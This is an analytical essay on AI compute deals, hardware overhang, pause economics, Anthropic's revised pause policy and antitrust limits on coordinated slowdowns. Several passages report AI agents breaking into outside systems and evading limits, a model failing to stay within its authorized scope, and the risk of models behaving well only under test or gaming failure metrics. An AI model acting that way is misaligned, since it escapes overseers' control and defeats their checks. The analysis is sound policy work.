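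| Case | Time to AGI | Hardware at arrival | Algorithmic efficiency at arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware grows 3.3 times a year, algorithms 3 times | 3.0 years | 36.5 times today's | 27 times today's |
| Hardware grows only 2 times a year | 3.9 years | 14.5 times | 69 times |
| Algorithms improve 6 times a year | 2.3 years | 16 times | 63 times |
| Developers use twice as large a share of existing chips for frontier AI | 2.7 years | 25 times | 20 times |

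Whether Altman's first premise holds therefore depends on why AGI comes early. If the reason is better algorithms, or developers using more of the existing chips for frontier AI, less hardware exists when AGI arrives. Using more of the existing chips also leaves fewer in reserve. But Lovely's objection is correct in this model if the reason is faster chip production, because AGI then arrives almost a year sooner than in the slow-hardware case, with two and a half times as much hardware in existence.

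His objection also applies to the second meaning of overhang. Suppose the best possible algorithms are 10,000 times as efficient as today's. With slow hardware growth, AGI arrives after algorithms improve 69-fold, leaving a further 145-fold improvement possible. With fast hardware growth, it arrives after only a 27-fold improvement, leaving 365-fold. Extra chips let developers reach AGI with less efficient algorithms, so the AGI has more left to improve. The commenter who expected an early AGI to leave a smaller gap was therefore right only if AGI comes early because of better algorithms.

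Under this model, the more compute the partnerships add, the less Altman's argument supports them. A deal that only moves chips to a frontier developer is like using existing hardware early, so it fits the argument fairly well, but a deal that pays for new factories adds compute and does not fit.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats algorithms as independent of hardware, although researchers need chips for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency eventually grows about 0.95 times as fast as experimental compute, measured in logarithms. If *h* is always 0.95 times *g*, the exponent becomes 1/1.95 however fast hardware grows. AGI then always arrives when the stock of hardware reaches about 35 times today's level, and extra chips bring that date forward without changing the level required.

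That would remove only half of Lovely's objection, because faster growth also shortens the last stretch before AGI. If algorithms improve as fast as hardware, going from a tenth of the effective compute AGI needs to the full amount takes about 12 months when hardware grows 3.3 times a year, and about 20 months when it only doubles. Many of the most useful safety experiments would probably happen in this period, so slower chip growth would give researchers about eight more months for them.

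*K* also matters, and nobody knows its value. If AGI needs only ten times today's effective compute, neither side's argument has much force, because the original model gives 3.3 times as much hardware at arrival with fast chip growth and 2.4 times with slow growth.

The model projects how much hardware will exist, but its largest omission is how quickly AI could use that hardware to improve itself after AGI arrives. A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post argued that takeoff speed is mostly a property of the technology, so companies cannot simply choose a slow takeoff. He gave illustrative odds for two equally likely worlds. Where alignment is hard and takeoff is fast, moving faster cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero. Where overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, moving faster raises it from 5% to 50%. On average, moving faster raises the chance of survival from 3%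 to 25%. But almost all of that gain comes from the assumed 50%, and he gave no evidence for it. That figure also depends on companies moving faster in a way that reduces the overhang, which making more chips may not do.

### If training pauses but chip production continues

The overhang argument works better as an objection to pausing training than as a reason to build chips. Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, describes the concern using a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on progress in AI capabilities. Hardware keeps improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can suddenly train with much more compute, and AI advances extremely quickly.

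How much more compute would be available depends on whether companies keep buying chips. Compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, so after five years the same budget would buy 7.6 times as much. If the world's total stock kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, it would be about 390 times as large after five years. Most of that growth would come from spending, and a ban would remove much of the reason to spend.

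A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimated that after a three-year pause, a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much compute. He assumed three new generations of Nvidia chips, each four times as good as the last. If compute per dollar instead grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, the gain would be only 3.4 times, so his estimate looks far too high.

A pause also delays AI, and the jump afterwards may cancel only part of the delay. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extremes, in which a developer that resumes training either catches up to where it would have been without the pause or continues at its old rate from where it stopped. AI Impacts says the truth is somewhere in between.

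We can use the model above to estimate what happens in between. Suppose every developer stops training larger models for one year, while hardware and algorithms still grow as in the table's first case.

| What continues during the pause | Net delay to AGI | Jump in effective compute afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Neither chip production nor algorithm research | 12 months | None |
| Chip production only | About 6 months | 3.3 times |
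| Algorithm research only | About 6 months | 3 times |
| Both | None | About 10 times |

If only chip production continues, the delay is about half as long as intended. On the slope that Whitfill and colleagues found for Llama and Qwen, a 3.3-fold jump in compute would multiply a model's time horizon by only about 1.7, equal to roughly three months of progress at the recent rate. Developers would also need months to do the larger training run, so the gain would not be immediate.

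*Against "argument from overhang risk"* similarly argues, in general terms, that a pause makes things worse only if the rebound is so fast that researchers reach each level of capability with less alignment progress than they would have made without the pause. It describes the delay as a first-order effect and overhang as a second-order one. A second-order effect can outweigh a first-order one, but someone who opposes a pause because of overhang has to show that it would in this case.

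If chip production and algorithm research both continue during a pause, the pause mostly saves up progress for later. Anthropic's recent six-week postponement resembles this case, since the company is still receiving chips and continuing its smaller research projects. Long supply contracts make it more likely that a broader pause would have the same effect. A developer that has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them will probably take delivery, and a supplier with prepaid production lines will probably keep them running.

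Heninger looked for examples of overhang in other technologies and found none. This is some evidence that progress doesn't usually rebound after an interruption, but it is weak evidence about AI, because few technologies depend on one input that could grow many times over during a pause of a few years.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Little hardware has stood idle in 2026 because chips have been scarce, but an overhang probably exists by Stein-Perlman's definition. If final training runs still use only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute, the company could do a run ten times as large by stopping its other research. With the same algorithms, the larger run would yield about six months of progress at the recent pace.

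A reserve of that size could produce a noticeable jump, but the developer would have to stop all experiments to use it, which would set back its research. The reserve also grows with the developer's fleet. If OpenAI buys ten times as many chips and keeps the same split, the largest training run it could do is still ten times the size of the one it actually does, and both are ten times larger than before.

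The strongest evidence against the second premise is that time horizons have grown faster since 2024 without a matching increase in compute growth. This looks like a steeper trend rather than a single leap, although small jumps are hard to detect because developers release models months apart. If better methods caused the acceleration, having few spare chips would not guarantee a slow takeoff.

GPT-5 is an example of the second kind of overhang, because it beat GPT-4.5 although it probably took less compute to train. The hardware for such a model already existed, and developers only needed to find a better way to use it. The improvement was one more step in a fast series of releases, which suggests that using up an overhang need not cause a sudden jump in progress.

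Gradual progress can still be too fast to manage. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a review of researcher Tom Davidson's compute-based forecast, compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the one next to it. Davidson predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. This transition would have no sudden jump, but many laws and institutions take more than four years to change.

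Recent experience better supports the premise that time close to AGI is especially valuable. If, as Amodei argues, the models of 2023 were too weak to show the behaviour researchers need to study, then waiting for more capable models did make safety research more useful. But this also weakens the case for hurrying now, because the more valuable period may already have begun, and extra chips would shorten it.

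Whether building early makes later progress more gradual also depends on when the chips are delivered. Much of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered is due between 2027 and 2031. If AGI takes until 2030, developers will already have used many of those chips to build it. If it arrives in 2027, most of the chips will come online during takeoff, when a hardware shortage might otherwise have slowed AI progress.

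## Whether the deals leave time and freedom for safety work

More chips make AI safer only if developers have time to study their models and are free to act on what they find. The compute deals could harm safety work by bringing more capable models sooner, leaving developers with fixed bills that push them to release those models, and intensifying the rivalry between companies. They could also help by giving safety researchers more computing power and supporting the revenue that pays for their work.

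### Less calendar time

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that new models could develop so quickly that it would not have enough time to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A flawed model that helps build its successor could also pass on its flaws, which would be hard to detect. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* links the possible lack of time to AI's growing role in Anthropic's research.

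The deals probably take little time away from safety work in the near term. In the earlier illustrative calculation, faster compute growth brought one-month tasks forward by two weeks to a month. Anthropic has postponed its next main training run by longer than that, at least six weeks, although this delay applies to only one company.

If compute growth would have halved without the deals, the same calculation gives a much greater loss, about 5 to 14 months. The upper end is within the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. So the deals took a lot of time from safety researchers only if compute growth would have slowed sharply without them.

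### What Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity

Anthropic's largest contracts give it few ways to stop paying.

| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Serious breach by Microsoft |
| Broadcom-related leases | About $161 billion | Only after a default |
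| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice, from March 2027 |

Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds up the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. With the Broadcom-related leases, the total is about $437 billion, nearly half of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has committed. The true share is probably higher, because smaller suppliers and landlords may have similar terms, but it is at most about three quarters, because Infobae lists $213.8 billion as conditional or open to termination.

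The 80% share reported in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* covered only the six partners in the September draft. The share fell as Anthropic added conditional contracts and more flexible ones, such as the later SpaceX agreements.

None of the reported grounds for ending the deals covers a decision by Anthropic to slow down for safety reasons. Even the SpaceX contract, the easiest to end, would be expensive to leave. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, so a 90-day notice period would cost about $9.3 billion. Giving notice also ends the contract, so a developer that wanted to pause for three months would lose the chips permanently.

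Some of these commitments constrain AI companies less than their size suggests. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that Anthropic must pay Amazon the difference if it spends less than the minimum. If it had spent only $80 billion by April 2036, it would owe another $30 billion. But the reported minimum covers ten years, so Anthropic could use less capacity for three months and make it up later. Sean also points out that customers pay only as cloud companies deliver capacity, so a late data centre delays payment.

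The chip leases leave less room for safety work because rent is due every quarter. Anthropic's five-year, $125.2 billion lease of TPU capacity averages $6.3 billion a quarter.

### An example of a three-month delay

Suppose a developer has a take-or-pay bill of $40 billion a year, or $10 billion a quarter. Of the quarterly bill, $3 billion covers compute for serving customers, $1 billion covers the final training run of its next model, and $6 billion covers experiments and other internal work. The developer earns $15 billion a quarter, and the next model would bring in another $3 billion in its first three months. The table compares this developer with one that pays only for the compute it uses.

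| What stops for three months | Sales lost | Compute not used | Result if it pays only for use | Result with take-or-pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release of a finished model | $3 billion | None | $3 billion worse off | $3 billion worse off |
| Final training run | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion worse off | $3 billion worse off |
| All training and research | $3 billion | $7 billion | $4 billion better off | $3 billion worse off |

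Take-or-pay contracts discourage broad pauses much more than narrow ones. The contract takes away the $7 billion that a developer would otherwise save by stopping all its research. It makes no difference to a developer that only holds back a finished model, because the chips stay busy.

The table leaves out what happens after the three months. If 5% of existing customers moved to a rival and stayed there, the developer would lose another $750 million a quarter, or $3 billion over a year. Stopping all research would also delay every later model.

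It also assumes that unused chips stay idle, which is unlikely while compute is scarce. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes a quarter in which Anthropic went from an operating profit to a loss after buying extra capacity to meet demand that exceeded what it had under contract. A developer in that position could pause a training run and use the freed chips to serve customers, which would let it buy less of its most expensive compute. Fixed payments will put more pressure on developers if demand weakens and the chips have no other use.

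A large fixed bill can also be a reason for caution, because a company still has to pay for its chips if an unsafe model causes an incident and officials order it to withdraw its products. Suppose a forced shutdown would cost the developer in the example a full quarter's revenue of $15 billion. A three-month delay that costs $3 billion then makes financial sense if it lowers the chance of a shutdown by at least 20 percentage points. Most safety work won't reduce the risk by that much in three months. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore release too early, because most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on other people.

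### Whether Anthropic could afford to wait

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months to September 2027, an average of $17.7 billion a quarter. That is slightly more than its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $17 billion, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Not all of the $70.7 billion is take-or-pay, and the payments will probably grow over the year.

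Anthropic could nevertheless survive a delay of a few months. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September. That would cover the next year's commitments twice over before counting revenue, though other costs, such as salaries, would use some of that money. Observer reports that Anthropic also expected to receive about $84.6 billion from its share sales if the shares sold at the middle of the planned price range.

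The financial pressure grows over time. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030. If that includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the average for the remaining three and a quarter years is about $117 billion a year, compared with revenue of about $68 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can keep up with these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing, and it expects that growth to come from better models.

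Anthropic is committed to paying billions for compute, but its customers can leave at any time, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Two customers without long-term contracts provided nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

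Some of the financing also depends on growth. A delay that reduced sales could trigger the higher interest rate on Broadcom's loan. Mint reports that Amazon will release up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones. According to UA.News, Google and AMD tie some of their funding to lease obligations or to bringing their equipment into use. A company that slowed its data centres for safety reasons could therefore wait longer for its money. Shareholders' money comes without such conditions, and Anthropic says the share sale could give it more freedom to choose equipment and sources of funding.

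Anthropic also has some legal protection against shareholders who want faster releases. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will elect a majority of the board. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to force a release. Lenders and suppliers, however, could still put pressure on the company through their contracts.

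Fixed payments could also influence decisions without anyone openly overruling the safety staff. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that it will get them right. When the evidence is unclear, executives who owe a large payment at the end of the quarter have a reason to conclude that the model is safe.

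### Rivalry

Anthropic's results for 2026 show how quickly a developer's growth can slow. Infobae reports that its revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' disappointment with several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Other factors, such as the season and the shortage of capacity, may also have contributed, but a developer whose customers can switch this easily has good reason to fear falling behind.

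Mowshowitz also concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core plan is to have its AI build better AI, and that the company believes it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Companies would compete on this scale without compute deals, however many chips they had, but the deals strengthen the rivalry by giving each developer more capacity that it needs to fill with paying customers.

### What the companies paused in 2026

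Several developers stopped or delayed some of their work in 2026, which tests how much their commitments bind them. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside systems or got around limits placed on them.

| Company and month | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | The launch of GPT-6 Astra, which began on 3 September |
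| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Releases of new models on 1 and 22 September |
| Meta, by September | Release of a Muse model | Mark Zuckerberg gave no length | Meta's support for continued rapid development |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | No end date when announced | Work on less capable models |
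| OpenAI, late September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | Availability of the earlier GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic, November | Start of its next main training run | At least six weeks | Smaller research projects and two model releases |

OpenAI's August pause, which it described in *Path to Astra* (2026), was short. GPT-6 Astra began reaching customers six days after the company restarted its largest run. The September pause was broader, and the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

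Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably OpenAI's biggest sacrifice, because the model was close to release. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The Los Angeles Times also reports that OpenAI held it back after it did poorly in safety evaluations. By late October, Mowshowitz was expecting a 6.2 version, so OpenAI may have lost one release without slowing the series much.

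Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after it announced its August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Observer describes as two variants of one underlying model, and promoted them for their speed and lower cost. It then postponed training a new model. The company has therefore slowed work on future capabilities while continuing to sell improvements to its existing models.

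Meta's delay is the hardest to assess. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it depends less than OpenAI or Anthropic on a new model to pay for its chips.

No company is known to have cancelled or reduced a compute contract because of a pause. OpenAI's Ohio deal became public on 17 August, the day before the company announced a pause. OpenAI was still negotiating over a site for its Jalapeño chips on 1 December. Anthropic signed its Nscale contract in August, the month it paused some training environments, and had enlarged its SpaceX agreements by October.

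These cases show that developers with huge compute bills can still delay some of their work. OpenAI gave up a planned release while it was taking on a 20-year lease. But most of the pauses were narrow or lasted only weeks. We would expect that if take-or-pay contracts mainly discourage broad pauses, though the companies may also have believed that narrow ones were enough. No developer has yet kept most of its research idle for three months while paying for the chips, so we can learn little from 2026 about whether one would.

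OpenAI's case is also hard to interpret because less is publicly known about its bills. It filed for a share sale confidentially in June, so investors cannot yet read a public prospectus like Anthropic's. According to the Los Angeles Times, Altman has signalled that OpenAI won't go ahead with the listing while safety risks are mounting. Staying private spares the company some pressure from public shareholders, though it still has to pay its suppliers.

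### Anthropic's changed pause policy

Anthropic used to have a rule for this situation. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe, regardless of what rivals did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced it with a roadmap of safety goals that the company calls ambitious but nonbinding, regular risk reports, and outside expert review in certain cases. The company also turned some of its safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

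The newsletter Memorandum reports that Anthropic's new policy requires a pause only if the company is a leader at the frontier and there is a material risk of catastrophe. Inadequate safeguards alone were enough to require a pause under the old policy, but a company in second place could now keep going with the same safeguards. Independent evaluators said the new standard was much harder to trigger.

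Anthropic's stated reason was competition. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that a careful developer that stops alone gives the lead to others and loses its influence over the technology's development. This is a serious argument if those others are less careful, but every developer can claim that its rivals are.

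There is little evidence that compute bills caused the change. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon start in April and May 2026, and its agreement on Broadcom's loan dates from March, all after the new policy took effect. Talks about these deals may have started earlier, and a company planning to borrow on this scale might not want a rule that could stop its research. Anthropic also raised $30 billion from investors that same month. But its public explanation fits the evidence without assuming that any of this played a part.

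The old pledge would have been more useful now than when Anthropic made it, because a firm rule is most useful when breaking it is tempting. In 2023 the company had fewer customers and smaller bills, so a pause would have cost it much less. If lenders and suppliers had known that Anthropic might have to pause, the company could also have asked for a right to suspend payments during a safety pause. Without a pledge, it had less reason to ask for this right, which would have been expensive and which suppliers might have refused.

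Voluntary delays continued after the pledge was dropped. Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow AI development, and Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the company would pace development only together with the rest of the industry. A month later, it postponed its next training run without waiting for anyone else. Without the pledge, executives decide case by case whether to delay, and can reverse the decision just as easily.

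### Computing power for safety research

The best-known attempt to reserve compute for safety failed. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

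Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute for its research. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, it would have mattered less over time, because it covered a fifth of the compute secured by mid-2023 rather than a fifth of the company's later compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, a fifth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 was only 2% of its capacity two years later. OpenAI may have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received, which would raise the 2% figure. A pledge meant to last needs to be a share of current capacity, and outsiders need a way to check it.

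More compute could be especially useful if AI systems can do safety research themselves. In an August 2026 study, automated researchers reduced ten alignment failures. A developer with spare computing capacity could run more of these researchers immediately instead of spending months hiring people.

The result is encouraging for failures that researchers already know about and can measure. It is weaker evidence about the failures that worry people most, such as a capable model that behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested. An automated researcher that tries to lower a measured failure rate may find a way to do so without fixing the fault, so people would still need time to check its work.

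Extra chips help some safety projects more than others because they mainly shorten the time spent running experiments. Suppose a project takes six months, with two spent running experiments and four spent interpreting results and checking a remedy. With four times as many chips, the experiments might take half a month, which would cut the project to four and a half months and save a quarter of the time. If automated researchers also halved the other four months, the project would take two and a half. Most of the possible saving therefore depends on whether people can trust AI to do the interpreting and checking.

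If safety research keeps the same share of a developer's growing supply of chips, its researchers get more chips, but so do the teams building more capable models. Safety research advances faster relative to those teams' work only if its share rises or its researchers get more out of each extra chip than those teams do. A pause that moves chips from training to safety research would raise its share. Under a take-or-pay contract, the developer must pay for the chips whether or not it uses them, which gives it a reason to use them for safety research during a pause rather than leave them idle.

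### Revenue and published spending

Compute deals also help developers earn the money that pays for safety staff, outside testing and security. Anthropic has enough cash that a shortage of skilled people or chips is more likely to limit its safety work than a lack of revenue. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and has been moving more than 100 technical staff, about 2% of that total, to safety and related work.

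One published safety expense is Anthropic's contract with Accenture, which includes independent evaluation and averages $200 million a year. That is about 0.3% of the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the year to September 2027. Evaluation is only one part of safety work and needs far fewer chips than training, so the comparison does not show what Anthropic spends on safety overall.

No frontier developer is known to publish the share of its compute that goes to safety research. The breakdown that Downing drew from Anthropic's prospectus separates the cost of serving customers from research, training and internal use, but does not list safety research separately. A published share would need a clear definition of safety research, because some work serves both safety and commercial purposes. For example, training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell. A developer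 that counted all such work could report a high share without doing more to prevent a catastrophe.

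## Whether the same companies could coordinate to slow down

The companies that plan chips, buildings and finance together could also use those ties to slow progress. In his September essay, Amodei suggested that companies could limit training compute, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Of these, only the limit on training compute mainly concerns chips.

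### Why chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can steer AI more easily through compute than through data or algorithms. A large stock of chips is hard to hide because it needs big buildings and a lot of electricity. Officials can count chips and estimate their computing power. Suppliers can refuse to deliver chips, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Finally, very few companies make advanced chips. TSMC and the three makers of high-bandwidth memory supply nearly all of the accelerators in the partnerships, so a limit they followed would affect almost every frontier developer outside China.

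Sastry and colleagues list slowing AI progress overall as one possible use of this control. They also warn that badly designed rules could invade privacy and concentrate power, and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

Later work turned the argument into plans for international agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the size of training runs and track AI chips. The coalition would also ban some research, partly because better methods would weaken the cap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them and whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues caution that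 engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

### Reporting large clusters

The mildest measure would require owners to report large groups of linked chips. A government could impose it without the companies' agreement, and the United States briefly did. President Biden's October 2023 order covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. About 5,700 Rubin GPUs, drawing only about 29 megawatts, would reach the cluster threshold at their 8-bit rating.

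Officials could compare an owner's report with electricity use, satellite images and the sales records of a few suppliers. They would probably notice if the report left out a gigawatt of capacity, but they might miss a developer that spread its chips over many small sites. Reporting alone would not limit how a developer uses its chips. It is useful mainly because officials would need the same information to enforce any of the stricter measures.

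### Limiting the size of training runs

A cap on training runs would need the agreement of every frontier developer, or a law that binds them all. Compliance would also be much harder to check than the number of chips. If the cap were 10²⁷ operations, twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a gigawatt of Rubin GPUs would reach it in 12 days, at the earlier estimate of 3 × 10²⁸ useful operations a year. The site's electricity meter would show that the chips were busy, but not whether they were training one large model, running experiments or answering customers' questions.

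Inspectors would therefore need computer logs or measurements of the traffic between chips. The independent evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could look at those logs, if the companies gave them access and the evaluators knew about every site.

A developer under a cap on the size of training runs could still use its chips for experiments, many smaller runs and longer computation when a model answers. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because much of it involves the same kind of computing.

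Better algorithms would also make the cap less effective over time. If training compute stopped growing but algorithms kept improving threefold a year, time horizons would double every 17 months, based on the slope that Whitfill and colleagues estimated. They would double every 7 months if training compute also grew 4.5-fold a year. That slowdown would be large, but horizons have recently grown faster than this model predicts, and a cap might not affect whatever causes the extra progress.

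### Delivering new chips more slowly

Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD could deliver fewer accelerators, or TSMC and the memory makers could supply fewer parts. Governments could have the same effect by requiring licences, as the United States already does for exports to China. Officials could check deliveries fairly easily, because there are few sellers, whose accounts, shipping records and factory output should match.

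The table starts from the recent growth rate of the world's stock of AI computing power, which has been 3.3 times a year. At that rate, each year's deliveries add 2.3 times the existing stock. The last column uses the proportional model, in which time horizons grow in step with compute, and assumes that the new growth rate continues.

| New deliveries | Stock after one year | Doubling time of time horizons |
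|---|---|---|
| As now | 3.3 times | 4.0 months |
| Cut by a tenth | 3.1 times | 4.3 months |
| Cut by half | 2.2 times | 6.2 months |
| Stopped | Unchanged | None, because horizons stop growing |

A small cut in chip deliveries would barely matter, and even a complete stop would leave developers with their existing chips. If OpenAI still divides its research compute as it did in 2024, it could do a training run ten times as large by giving up its experiments. Slower deliveries would therefore affect the next model less than the ones after it. Developers that expected the cut would have a reason to order more in advance, and chips that factories kept making would pile up for later use.

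### Conditions in supply contracts and loans

A supplier and its customer could agree on safety conditions without involving anyone else. For example, Nvidia could back each new building only if the tenant had passed an outside safety audit. Suppliers already attach commercial conditions to their support, as Nvidia did in Ohio. None of the partnerships is known to include a condition about the pace of AI development.

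A contract could also let a developer postpone payments during a safety pause that independent evaluators had confirmed. The developer in the earlier example has a take-or-pay bill of $10 billion a quarter. If its suppliers deferred one quarter's bill for a year at 9% interest, it would owe an extra $900 million. It would still owe the $10 billion, so it would not save money by leaving chips idle, but a pause would be much less likely to leave it short of cash.

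The supplier could verify how many chips it had delivered and whether an audit had taken place, but it would not know what the developer was running on the chips. A developer could also use chips from elsewhere. Anthropic has at least five large sources of compute, and Google designs its own accelerators, so one supplier's conditions would not constrain either company much. The conditions would be more effective if all the suppliers adopted them, but that might break competition law.

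### Suppliers profit from volume

Nvidia's latest forecast implies revenue of about $740 billion in fiscal 2028. If Nvidia delivered a tenth less at the same prices, it would lose about $74 billion in revenue. But chips are so scarce that it could probably charge more, and a price rise of 11% would make up the difference. Suppliers might therefore tolerate a modest cut, but they would be less likely to accept a deep one, because Nvidia has committed $390 billion to components and manufacturing capacity that it would struggle to use.

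Suppliers that agree to make less and charge more are acting like a cartel. The three companies that make high-bandwidth memory were all involved in the DRAM price-fixing case, and a competition authority would see an agreement among them to slow deliveries as very similar, whatever its purpose.

### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and "naked" limits on output, as illegal *per se*, without considering whether they did any good. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A court could place an agreement among rivals to train smaller models in either category, and that choice would probably decide the case.

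Companies that agree to slow down for safety may still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the idea that competition itself was too dangerous. AI companies would need to avoid arguing that competing to build models faster leads to unsafe models.

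Lawyers disagree about whether the same companies could legally coordinate to slow down, and Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes several of them. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and that the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects them. This doctrine allows restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the AI companies have limited their options by talking about slowing down. In his view, they could instead have proposed to develop safety procedures together, which would have delayed releases.

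Even a shared safety standard can create antitrust risk if companies agree not to exceed it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to do better than the law required on exhaust cleaning, after they had worked together on the technology. AI companies could reduce this risk by agreeing only on minimum standards and leaving each other free to do more.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, and Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* relays a report that the three were working on an industry standards body. By October, AI companies had gone further and asked Congress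 and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thinks the combination would protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made much the same complaint.

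Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a narrower way for companies to coordinate. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited AI developers to bring him specific concerns, and the department was reportedly considering new guidance. He pointed to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks. That policy would probably cover a warning about escaped AI agents, but it does not clearly cover an agreement about how much compute to use or when to release a model.

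Companies also lack general guidance. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports that they had asked for comments on a replacement but had not issued one by July 2026. In November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection.

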